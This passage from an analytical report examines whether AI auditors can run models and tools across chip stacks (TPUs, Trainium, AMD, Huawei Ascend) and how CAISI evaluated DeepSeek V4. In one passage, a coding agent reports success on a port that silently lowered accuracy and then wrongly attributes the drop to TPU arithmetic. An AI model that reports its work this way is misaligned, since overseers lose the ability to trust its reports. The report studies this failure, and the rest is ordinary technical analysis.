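Some of the delays recur, however. XLA compiles for inputs of a fixed size, so a poorly written program may recompile whenever a prompt has a new length. Engineers can avoid most of this by padding prompts to a few standard lengths. If XLA has no version of an operation, PyTorch/XLA stops recording, sends the data to the CPU, runs the operation there and then resumes. Mince and colleagues also point to slow data transfer, because PyTorch, unlike TensorFlow, could not prepare the next batch of data while the TPU was busy.

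They offer these explanations as anecdotal observations and did not measure how much each contributed. They say they didn't go deeper partly because they couldn't see all of CUDA's internals.

### A PyTorch tool on TPUs and JAX code on GPUs

Suppose that in 2023 an auditor had a testing tool written in PyTorch and access only to TPUs. If the tool used ten functions, and each had the study's 17% chance of not running at all, the chance that all ten would run was about 15%. This is a rough guide, because a real tool doesn't use functions at random and missing features tend to cluster. An engineer can replace a broken function or run it on the CPU, but somebody has to find the problem first, and the auditor may have only a few days with the model.

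PyTorch's poor portability mattered most for white-box audits of closed models on a developer's TPUs, because an auditor of an open-weight model could rent an Nvidia GPU instead.

An auditor with JAX code and only Nvidia GPUs was in a far better position, because 62 of the 63 JAX functions passed their tests on the GPU. In the worst case, JAX was about seven times slower on the GPU, a modest T4, than on the TPU. Nvidia also supports this combination and publishes a guide to measuring JAX's speed on its hardware, *Profiling JAX programs on GPU*.

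The difference arises because Google designed JAX around XLA, which can generate code for both GPUs and TPUs. PyTorch's developers started with other ways of running code, and Mince and colleagues describe its XLA support as "tacked on in a separate library". JAX models were therefore easier to move to Nvidia's GPUs than PyTorch models were to move to Google's TPUs.

Mince and colleagues nevertheless present JAX as locked into one stack because it ran faster on TPUs. That seems the wrong conclusion for an auditor, who can usually tolerate a slower run but not a function that won't run at all. By that standard, JAX was the least locked-in of the three frameworks. But the result covers only JAX's standard functions, and a developer who writes TPU kernels by hand can still produce JAX code that won't run on a GPU.

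JAX code still runs on both kinds of chip, but measuring its performance can require different tools. *Performance Benchmarking of Tensor Trains for accelerated Quantum-Inspired Homogenization* (2025) describes running JAX code for an engineering calculation on a GPU and a TPU. JAX's own profiler, which records what a program does on the chip, worked for the TPU. On the GPU, it did not count work done inside Nvidia's precompiled libraries and greatly underestimated the speed, so the researchers used an Nvidia tool instead.

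Sara Hooker, one of the 2023 study's five authors, had earlier described a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. The study's appendix gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition whose operations ran inefficiently in TensorFlow. The authors admit that such losses are hard to count because ideas that were never developed are never published. Similarly, if researchers develop auditing methods mainly where PyTorch works well, methods for other stacks may never be written, and no failed audit would show that they were missing.

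### Evidence since 2023

Mince and colleagues published their test code, but nobody appears to have repeated the study. It used PyTorch 1.12, which came out in 2022, and chips that were already old and small by the standards of large language models. It also did not test models spread over many chips, as the largest ones are. PyTorch's support for TPUs has changed a lot since, most recently with TorchTPU, so the 44% is not a reliable estimate of today's failure rate.

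The closest newer study of PyTorch functions leaves out TPUs. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) counted how many of PyTorch's basic operations could run on each company's accelerator. Nvidia and AMD both supported 488, Intel 449, Huawei's Ascend 407 and Apple's Mac chips 332. They then assembled 100,000 artificial models from pieces of real ones and tried to run them on all five. Among the models that ran on every chip, AMD's outputs matched Nvidia's within a small tolerance 99.8% of the time, Intel's 99.6%, Huawei's about 95% and Apple's 86%. Artificial models with random inputs probably fail more often than real ones. The results suggest that an auditor with AMD or Intel chips would have had much less trouble in 2025 than the 2023 TPU figures might imply.

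AI can now write some of the missing kernels. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, wrote kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six hardware platforms, and 83% to 96% were correct, depending on the platform. Speed was less consistent. The agent's speedup score was 0.86 on Nvidia's hardware but 0.18 on another platform.

*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on moving whole programs to TPUs. In it, Claude Code, with the newer Opus 5.5, moved ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia L4 GPU to a TPU, mainly through PyTorch/XLA. Nine eventually ran, and eight either preserved the original paper's main result or matched what the code did on the GPU. The median project took the agent about two hours and $10 in model fees, and people had to step in 2.4 times per project on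 average.

Once the agent had fixed the code, the huge slowdowns of 2023 were gone. Five of the nine projects finished sooner on the TPU, though one did so only because its training stopped early, and the slowest took 2.6 times as long as on the GPU. This suggests that the earlier slowdowns were a poor guide to the speed of whole programs, but it doesn't prove that compilation caused them, because the chips and software were also newer. The sample was also favorable, because Sun and colleagues chose projects with an experiment that fit on one 16-gigabyte chip and screened out those with obvious obstacles.

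Of 70 runs, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. The most common cause was the way PyTorch/XLA delays and compiles operations, which could make each step tens of times slower while the program kept running.

Other silent failures changed the results. When the agent moved one project to four TPU chips, the program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. A library was limiting the size of each chip's training updates before averaging them, whereas on the GPU it applied the limit once to the update for the whole batch. Asked to explain the drop, the agent attributed it to the TPU's coarser arithmetic. But the same code had scored 86.54% on a single TPU chip with the same arithmetic. An auditor with only the four-chip result would have had no reason to suspect the library.

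## TorchTPU and other efforts to make model code portable

PyTorch/XLA, the library behind many of those failures, is being phased out. On October 20, 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, an open-source replacement that lets PyTorch use a TPU much as it uses an Nvidia GPU. Amazon had released a similar project for its Trainium chips the day before. Both make it easier to run public models and PyTorch tools on chips other than Nvidia's. They help auditors of closed models much less, because the developer still decides who sees the model's code.

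### Why PyTorch/XLA fell short

PyTorch normally works in eager mode, running each operation immediately, so a programmer can stop anywhere and print a value. PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020, instead compiled operations in batches. According to Simpson, users had to edit their code to mark the parts to compile, compilation was very slow, and there was no real eager mode. The library also lagged behind PyTorch's newer methods for spreading work over many chips.

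*Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia*, an account by researchers who used PyTorch/XLA, calls arrays of changing size "the enemy" because XLA needs every size in advance. The researchers could get an existing training script running on a group of TPUs within weeks. They considered this a good result because rewriting the script for another framework would have taken months. But weeks of porting would use up most of an auditor's time, even under the 20-day standard in the EU's code of practice.

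*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a post by Google's engineers, reports that PyTorch/XLA also required every chip's process to run identical code when a program used several chips. Ordinary PyTorch programs often break this rule, for example by having one process keep a log, and developers had to find and remove such differences. An auditor's script that saved activations from only one chip would also have broken the rule.

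### How TorchTPU runs a model

A user can move a simple PyTorch program to a TPU by changing the device name from "cuda" to "tpu". This works because PyTorch keeps separate implementations of each operation for different devices and chooses one according to where the data is. PyTorch also reserves a slot, PrivateUse1, for chips that it doesn't support itself, and TorchTPU uses that slot.

When a program multiplies two matrices, TorchTPU translates the operation into StableHLO, and XLA and the proprietary libtpu compile and run it, as they do for JAX. TorchTPU keeps the compiled version, so the next multiplication of the same size can start without recompiling.

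A user can run the program in four modes. Debug mode sends one operation at a time and waits for each to finish, which makes errors easy to locate. Strict mode, the default, also sends operations one at a time but doesn't wait for them to finish. DeferAndFuse mode delays operations and merges them into larger ones as the program runs. In the fourth mode, torch.compile, PyTorch captures a whole section of the program and XLA optimizes it as a unit.

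van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), in *TorchTPU*, a set of conference slides from April, give timings for two small models on one TPU:

| Mode | Gemma 3 (270 million weights), one training step | Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | 2.9 seconds | 0.31 seconds |
| Strict | 0.64 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| DeferAndFuse | 0.29 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Compiled | 0.047 seconds | 0.067 seconds |

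Compiling made the Gemma step almost 14 times faster than the default mode, but the Llama pass less than three times faster. The slower modes are still useful for inspection. In strict mode, each layer's output is an ordinary PyTorch array that a tool can read, while the faster modes may merge it into a larger operation. An auditor could study a few prompts in strict mode and run the full test set compiled. Merging operations can change the rounding, so the auditor should check that the model gives the same answers in both modes before using one to explain the other.

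Users can also add their own kernels to TorchTPU, written in Pallas or Helion. Helion is a newer language from the PyTorch project that isn't specific to one company's chips.

### Which models run

In the April slides, van Greunen and colleagues report downloading 4,315 models from Hugging Face and trying each on an ordinary processor and a TPU. Of these, 2,968 (68.8%) ran on both. Another 289 failed because they used operations that TorchTPU lacked, and 19 hit bugs. The remaining 1,039 had problems with the test scripts, the system or the models themselves. If those are excluded, about 91% of the models ran on both.

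Only 14 missing operations accounted for all 289 unsupported models, so adding one common operation may get dozens of models working. An auditor's chance of success depends more on whether a particular model uses one of the missing operations than on the overall percentage of models supported.

By October the project had "validated out-of-box execution" on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, according to Simpson. TorchTPU then supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations, not counting those that PyTorch builds out of others. For the core set, it could also run the backward pass, which computes the gradients an auditor needs for fine-tuning or for a gradient-based search for harmful prompts.

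The 5,000 figure is impressive, but it is easy to read too much into it. A model can run and still give different answers than it does on a GPU. The list also includes older and much smaller models, such as the text encoder BERT and the image classifier ResNet, which are far easier to run than a large language model spread over many chips.

For large language models, support in inference engines is probably the better evidence. Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* lists versions of vLLM and SGLang that use TorchTPU to run open models including Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4. Most of these use the standard PyTorch model code, with Pallas kernels for the most compute-intensive parts. The *AI inference glossary* from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, explains that engineers no longer have to rebuild each model's features across the boundary between PyTorch and JAX.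 This should let new models run on TPUs sooner after release, which would help anyone trying to test them quickly.

### Speed and outside tests

Simpson cautions that changing "cuda" to "tpu" won't give the TPU's best speed, because the sizes and operations in a model may suit GPUs. For example, many models split their attention step (the part that relates each token to the others) into "heads" that each handle 64 numbers per token. Current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently when each head handles 128 or 256. Basile and colleagues suggest changing the model. A developer can make that change in its next model, but an auditor who made it would no longer be testing the original model.

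Operations whose output size depends on the data are another problem. PyTorch's masked_select, for instance, keeps only the numbers that pass a test, so the size of its output isn't known until it runs. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, use operations like this to sort the tokens.

In the most detailed outside test of TorchTPU, *From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU*, Lukyanenko (2026) moved a small puzzle-solving model with 3.4 million weights from an Nvidia A100 to a TPU. Coding agents did the programming while Lukyanenko chose what to measure. Before the training program would run on the TPU, they had to remove four patterns common in GPU code, including the use of masked_select and frequent copying of single numbers back to the main processor. Inspection tools often copy values out in a similar way, so they may need similar changes.

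One round of training took 142.7 seconds on the A100 and 234.8 seconds on four TPU chips. Turning on DeferAndFuse cut the TPU time to 176.5 seconds without code changes. Most of the remaining time went to attention, which ran at about 3 trillion operations per second, compared with 361 trillion for a large matrix multiplication on the same chip. Attention's small matrices filled only about 2.5% of the TPU's matrix unit. After a rewrite of the attention code, a round took 132 seconds, slightly less than on the A100.

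The search program that used the model to solve puzzles improved even more. The first version was 5.7 times slower than an existing JAX version on the same TPUs, but the final one was 25% faster per search step, and its solutions to six test puzzles had the same total length. Lukyanenko also reported a problem with how TorchTPU handled attention, and the project's developers fixed it.

The test covered only one small model, and matching one A100 took four TPU chips. It still gives a fair idea of "out of the box" performance. The first working version was usable, but getting good speed took skilled work. For an auditor with a few thousand prompts, running 1.65 times slower than on a GPU is an annoyance, while running 5.7 times slower could use up all the time allotted for a short evaluation.

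Lukyanenko also found that TorchTPU stops with an error when it lacks an operation. PyTorch/XLA would instead run the operation on the CPU without alerting the user. An auditor is better off with an error, though it is frustrating, than with a program that slows down for no apparent reason.

Before TorchTPU's public release, SemiAnalysis benchmarked Google's TPUv7 running Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on the TorchTPU version of vLLM. TPUv7 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs, but Nvidia stayed ahead when models used 4-bit numbers, which TPUv7 can't process natively. Google limited the first round to requests with long prompts and fairly short answers, so the result may not hold for other workloads. The benchmark also tested speed, so it provides little evidence about whether the TPU's answers match those from a GPU.

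In April, Basile and colleagues were still working on the delay when a program first runs and on recompilation when prompts change length. Google's documentation now describes how to reduce recompiling by setting limits on array sizes, but in November Lukyanenko still found that only fixed sizes were reliable. In late October the public version of TorchTPU was still an early one, 0.2.0, according to Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026).

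### Amazon's TorchNeuron

Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), released TorchNeuron as a public beta on October 19. Like TorchTPU, it uses PyTorch's PrivateUse1 slot, with the device name "neuron". Both offer an eager mode for research and debugging and torch.compile for speed. TorchNeuron users write custom kernels in Amazon's NKI language. Cheng (2026) reports in *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium* that the code has an Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and change it.

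TorchNeuron works only on the second and third generations of Trainium. *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개 (2026)*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, reports that torch.compile needs fixed array sizes and recompiles for each new size. In November AWS previewed a version of SGLang for Trainium that runs several large open models, including Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

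The release notes also show how a software update can change a model's results on the same chip. When Amazon's compiler converted a whole number to a format too small to hold it, it used to "saturate", or use the closest value that fit. A signed 8-bit integer can't exceed 127, so 200 became 127. The compiler now wraps around, as PyTorch does on other processors, and 200 becomes −56. This makes code more portable, but a program that relied on the old behavior will give different results.

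This release also changes the default format of a kernel for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers. AWS warns that the change "alters numerics without raising an error". An auditor who repeats a test a month later should therefore record the software version as well as the chip, and may need to reinstall the old version to get the old score.

Reinstalling may get harder. AWS will stop supporting PyTorch/XLA for running models on its current chips in the next release. In May, PyTorch announced that TorchTPU would replace PyTorch/XLA once TorchTPU became public. Anyone who adapted an auditing tool to PyTorch/XLA will have to adapt it again.

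### Portability below the framework

TorchTPU and TorchNeuron connect PyTorch to a chip. Other projects try to make code portable lower in the stack.

OpenXLA, the project that develops XLA and StableHLO, works at the compiler level. A framework translates a model into StableHLO once, and each chip needs only a compiler that accepts StableHLO. The PyTorch project describes XLA as serving TPUs, GPUs and Trainium. In the simplified account by van Greunen and colleagues, PyTorch has about 300 basic operations and StableHLO has about 110. A chip company therefore has less to support than if it started from PyTorch.

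JAX can also save a model's computation as a StableHLO file, which someone else can compile for a different chip without the original Python code. In principle, a developer could give an auditor this file along with the weights. But any Pallas kernels in it would work only on TPUs, and the file would reveal the model's architecture, so a company that keeps its architecture secret would have little reason to share it.

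Triton works one level down, on kernels. An engineer writes a kernel once in a Python-like language, and Triton compiles it for Nvidia or AMD GPUs. PyTorch generates Triton code when a user runs torch.compile on a GPU. For TPUs, the slides by van Greunen and colleagues list only Pallas and Helion as kernel languages. If an open-weight model's code includes a hand-written Triton kernel, someone has to replace the kernel before the code will run through TorchTPU. Helion could reduce this problem because it generates Triton code on GPUs and TorchTPU also accepts it, but only for kernels that engineers choose to write in it.

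AMD's HIP is so similar to CUDA that AMD's tools can convert much existing CUDA code by renaming functions. For example, cudaMalloc, CUDA's command for reserving GPU memory, becomes hipMalloc. Engineers still have to rewrite code that depends on details of Nvidia's chips, such as instructions written directly in PTX. AMD's version of PyTorch uses HIP underneath and keeps "cuda" as the device name, so a tool written purely in PyTorch usually needs no changes. That probably helps explain why AMD's chips came so close to Nvidia's in the 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues.

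Nvidia's license doesn't appear to prevent this kind of conversion. Its clause against translation covers the output of Nvidia's tools, whereas HIP's converters start from source code that a programmer wrote. The clause is a bigger threat to projects such as ZLUDA, which aim to run compiled CUDA programs on other GPUs. Auditors should rarely need such a project, because a model's weights are not a compiled CUDA program and most open-weight models come with PyTorch code. They might need one if a developer supplied an important kernel only in compiled form.

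### Porting with AI agents

Where no portable route exists, the code has to be rewritten, and AI agents increasingly do this work. Sun and colleagues and *KernelGenBench* both reported high success rates for such agents. In Lukyanenko's port, agents also handled the speed problems, while a person decided how to judge the results.

Chip companies now supply tools for moving models to their chips. In August, AWS added one that moves a Hugging Face model to its version of vLLM and another that checks whether the moved model is equivalent to the original. Google's tool, still in preview, works with coding assistants such as Claude Code. Google Cloud says the tool finds replacements for unsupported operations and then compares each layer's output with the output on an ordinary processor, but gives no success rate.

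Comparing layers is a good way to catch a badly written kernel, because it shows where the numbers first go wrong. But different chips round differently, so the tool has to accept small differences, and a small error could pass as rounding. The comparison would also have missed the most worrying failure that Sun and colleagues found, in which the layers were fine but a library limited the training updates separately on each chip. An auditor faces that risk when fine-tuning a model, but not when only running it.

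AI agents make lock-in easier to overcome, but they also make checking the result more important. If a ported model scores lower on a safety test than the developer reported, the auditor must be able to show that the port didn't cause the difference. Running a few hundred of the same prompts on the original stack would help, but the auditor would need access to that stack.

### Who benefits

Auditors who already have TPUs or Trainium chips gain the most from portable model code. In 2023 they might have spent days getting a tool to work. Now a popular open-weight model and a PyTorch tool will often both run after small changes. Auditors who could have rented an Nvidia GPU anyway get a wider choice of suppliers and perhaps a lower price.

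A closed model on the developer's own TPUs is the harder case. If the developer wrote the model in PyTorch, TorchTPU should let an auditor's PyTorch tools run beside it on those machines. If the model is in JAX, TorchTPU doesn't help, because it can't convert it. Someone would have to rewrite the model in PyTorch, and only people with the private code could do that reliably.

Even with the weights and the model code, an auditor would need to know how to divide a large model among many chips, which is called sharding. Google and Meta publish sharding recipes for some open models, including one for a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion weights that they tested on up to 8,192 TPUs. Developers usually keep the recipes for their own models private, along with the kernels that make those models fast. An auditor who has to recreate them may end up with a correct copy that is too slow or expensive to test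 thoroughly.

Google also still controls most of the supply of TPUs. Lukyanenko's public notebooks use eight older TPU chips that Kaggle, Google's data science site, offers for free. With 16 gigabytes each, the eight chips together could hold at most about 60 billion weights at 16 bits, enough for many open models but not the largest. An auditor who needs more normally has to rent from Google. In May 2025 Google Cloud began letting customers check availability up to 120 days ahead and request TPUs for particular dates. Booking ahead suits an annual audit with a known schedule but is less helpful to an evaluator who gets access to a new model a week before release.

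## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips

On April 24, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, after adapting it to Huawei's Ascend chips. Few auditors outside China have those chips. Within about a week, a US government body tested the model on Nvidia GPUs and published the results. The adaptation to Huawei's chips seems to have caused the testers little trouble, but their results are better evidence of how V4 behaves on Nvidia's hardware than on Huawei's.

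### How DeepSeek adapted V4 to Ascend

In February, Reuters reported from two unnamed sources that DeepSeek had not given Nvidia or AMD early access to V4. Developers usually share a major model with chipmakers before release so that engineers can tune their software for it, and DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia before. This time Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers got a head start of several weeks.

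Hours after the release, Huawei announced that all its Ascend "supernodes", which link many chips into one large system, supported V4. It also said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of the training of V4 Flash, a smaller version with 284 billion weights. Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also trained V4 on Nvidia chips. In February, a US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, apparently violating US export controls.

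Whatever chips it used for training, DeepSeek had not abandoned Nvidia's software. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the chips running it spend much of their time passing tokens to experts on other chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a kernel that hides this delay by splitting the experts into small groups and computing on one group while the data for the next is in transit. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips, and it ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong alternative. The company then published the CUDA version, so anyone with suitable Nvidia GPUs started with one of V4's hardest kernels already written.

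### Launch day on Nvidia and AMD

Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that the inference engines vLLM and SGLang both ran V4 Pro on Nvidia GPUs as soon as it was public. SGLang's developers may have had some help from DeepSeek, which they thank for its "Day-0 collaboration" in LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). Nvidia's lack of early access may have mattered less to its customers than it sounds, because open-source developers did much of the work of supporting the model.

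Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, did worse. One of its kernels assumed that the model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, as V4 Flash does, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. At first a check caught the mismatch and stopped the engine with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the kernel, so for more than a week the engine's default settings produced corrupted text from V4 Pro. Shan and colleagues eventually found the fault and wrote a fix. An auditor using Nvidia's chips and engine could have tested a broken copy of the model without seeing any error.

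On launch day, the only method Shan and colleagues could get working on AMD's MI355X produced one or two tokens per second for each user. A 20,000-token answer, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length, would take about three to six hours at that rate. SGLang on Nvidia's B200s produced nearly 200 tokens per second for a single user, enough to finish the same answer in under two minutes. V4 ran on AMD's chips that week, but too slowly for a serious evaluation.

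The problem was mostly missing software. AMD's engineers replaced slow, general-purpose PyTorch routines with kernels written for the chip, and within 26 days raised performance more than 100-fold. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model, now lists the MI355X as a tested option, with a score of about 95% on grade-school math problems. So lock-in delayed an AMD user by weeks, which is a long time for an evaluator who wants results while a model is new, though not for most other purposes.

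Huawei's CANN software also ran V4 on the first day. According to Shan and colleagues, CANN and CUDA were the only two software stacks that ran it properly that day, and only CUDA had done so for DeepSeek's previous generation of models.

### How CAISI ran its test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested V4. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since been renamed again, and its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows a wider change in the Trump administration's vocabulary. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes one department's instructions to its staff. NIST's older pages still use CAISI, the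 center's name when it tested V4.

CAISI published its findings on May 1. Because the weights were public, it could run the model without DeepSeek's permission. It used rented cloud servers with two kinds of Nvidia GPU, the H200 and the newer B200. It followed the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the system prompt, limits on text length, randomness in choosing tokens and maximum reasoning effort.

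CAISI then checked its setup by comparing its GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro with DeepSeek's own. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard even for people with doctorates in other fields. DeepSeek's score was 90.1%, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a summary of the model's published details. CAISI got 90.4%, a difference of less than one question.

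GPQA-Diamond was also one of the nine benchmarks in the evaluation itself:

| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
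| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition math | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition math | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition math | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and statistically estimated its score on the full set. For the hacking and software tasks, CAISI used a standard program that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. It also capped the number of tokens V4 could use on each of these tasks.

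### The eight-month estimate

From these results, CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best US models. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams, with models in place of students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months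 earlier.

DeepSeek's paper gives a lower estimate of three to six months, but only for standard reasoning tests, so the two figures partly measure different things. On the five science and math benchmarks in CAISI's table, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four and trailed it by one point on the fifth. On the other four benchmarks, which cover hacking, software and abstract puzzles, V4 trailed by 5 to 17 points.

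The size of the lag therefore depends on how much weight those four tests get. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so the ARC puzzles and hacking each counted as much as the three math contests together, and V4's hacking result came from a partial run. Another equally reasonable weighting would give a different number of months. The margin of error on V4's ability score, 28 points either way, doesn't account for the choice of weighting.

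CAISI's choice of tests still has some merit. It committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and two of them, PortBench and the ARC puzzles, are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them. V4's weaker scores on both suggest that the public tests make it look a little better than it is. But CAISI is hardly neutral, since its duties now include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). Someone with less at stake should also estimate how far China trails the United States, which is possible because V4's weights are public.

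The estimate also applies to the preview, which DeepSeek replaced on August 13 with an official release that is much better at agent tasks. The score on DeepSWE, a software test, rose from 12.8 to 62.7. The preview's weights remain available, so auditors can still repeat CAISI's work if they download that version.

### Memory and cost

V4 Pro is too big for one GPU, and the number it needs depends on how many bits each weight takes up. At 8 bits, or one byte, its 1.6 trillion weights take up 1.6 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve could hold the weights. At 4 bits, the weights take up 0.8 terabytes and would fit on six.

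DeepSeek's files mix the two formats. The experts, which make up most of the model, use 4 bits per weight, and most of the rest uses 8. vLLM puts the preview at about 865 gigabytes on disk, which works out at roughly 4.3 bits per weight and takes seven H200s. (Elsewhere the same guide gives the mixed-format files as about 960 gigabytes, which would still fit on seven.)

| Format | Size of the weights | H200s needed to hold them |
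|---|---|---|
| All 8-bit | 1,600 GB | 12 |
| DeepSeek's mixed format | about 865 GB | 7 |
| All 4-bit | 800 GB | 6 |

In practice, an auditor would rent eight of these GPUs, because cloud companies usually offer them in servers of eight. Such a server has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, according to ThakiCloud's *GLM-5.2*. Loading V4 in the mixed format leaves about 260 gigabytes for the engine's working data, mainly the stored results that let the model refer back to earlier text. vLLM's developers recommend this setup, but with a limit of 800,000 tokens instead of V4's full million.

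The 4-bit format matters more on an H200 than on a B200 because only the B200 has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Local Deployment* describes two ways to run the model on an H200. The engine can keep the 4-bit weights and use a special kernel, or the auditor can download a version that SGLang's developers converted to 8 bits. For V4 Pro, the 8-bit version would need a second server and roughly double the hardware bill.

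Renting eight GPUs for a week comes to 1,344 GPU-hours. Prices vary a lot between cloud companies and contracts, but the week would cost about $5,400 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, or about $13,400 at $10. Staff time would probably cost more than the rental. A university group could afford this for one important model, but not for every new release.

Using DeepSeek's online service might be cheaper. CAISI allowed up to a million "weighted" tokens for each hacking challenge and half a million for each SWE-Bench problem, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a fraction. At DeepSeek's launch prices, a million weighted tokens would cost at most about $7, assuming that repeated input gets the company's discount. One attempt at all 285 hacking challenges and 489 SWE-Bench problems would then cost no more than about $3,700. But the auditor would have to send the test questions to DeepSeek,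 which would make it hard to keep a benchmark private, and couldn't choose which chip ran the model.

### What the matching GPQA score can rule out

The matching score is good evidence that CAISI hadn't made a serious mistake. If its engine had corrupted the model's calculations as TensorRT-LLM did, the GPQA score would almost certainly have collapsed. A wrong chat template or a limit that cut off the model's reasoning would probably have lowered it too.

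The test could have missed smaller faults. CAISI later gave the score a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The comparison with DeepSeek's score is somewhat more precise, because both tests used the same questions. Still, a fault that lowered the score by two points would change only about four answers, and V4's recommended settings introduce enough randomness that this many could change between two runs on the same machine.

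Readers also can't tell from the score which number format CAISI used, because scores can be nearly the same in different formats. V4 Pro scored 89.49% on GPQA before NVIDIA converted the model's experts to its own 4-bit format, and 89.33% after. CAISI did not state the format or name its inference engine, so another auditor who got different results would have trouble finding out why.

A more serious limitation is that GPQA questions are short, whereas the hacking and software tests can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens. V4 handles long text unusually, by compressing the text it has already processed, and engine developers had to write new code for this in a hurry. In its launch-week tests, LMSYS couldn't get a rival engine to answer prompts of 200,000 tokens or more within the time limit, though it said a better configuration might exist. A fault in the long-text code could lower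 the scores that put V4 eight months behind without affecting its GPQA score.

There is no sign that this happened to CAISI, but the GPQA check wouldn't have detected it. SWE-Bench Verified might have served as a second check. DeepSeek had reported 80.6% on it, and CAISI got 74%. CAISI said its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the test couldn't distinguish a serving fault from a difference in method.

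If DeepSeek used Nvidia GPUs to get its 90.1%, CAISI compared two results from Nvidia chips and learned nothing about Huawei's. If DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips, the match suggests that V4 answers short science questions about equally accurately on both. Even then, an average score would not show that the two versions refuse the same harmful requests or make the same rare mistakes.

This matters to customers because Huawei's chips have handled part of DeepSeek's online service since the launch, according to Shan and colleagues. A tester could look for a difference directly by running the same weights and prompts on both kinds of chip. Wen and colleagues did something similar in 2025, but only with artificial models. An outside tester would have struggled to find the hardware in April. DeepSeek was so short of high-end computing that it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash,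 and it expected Pro's price to fall once Huawei's new supernodes shipped in volume later in the year.

These gaps are tolerable for CAISI's purpose because it was measuring what the model can do, and anyone outside China who downloads V4 will probably run it on Nvidia GPUs too.

### CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

CAISI has evaluated other Chinese open-weight models, and its later reports describe the setup in more detail. In December 2025, it published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking without naming the chips or the number format, and referred readers to an earlier report for its methods. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) has a full appendix on the setup.

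| Detail | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Chips | Not stated | H200, B200 | H200, B200, B300 |
| Number format | Not stated | Not stated | 8-bit |
| Inference engine | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Developer's scores that CAISI reproduced | None mentioned | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 |

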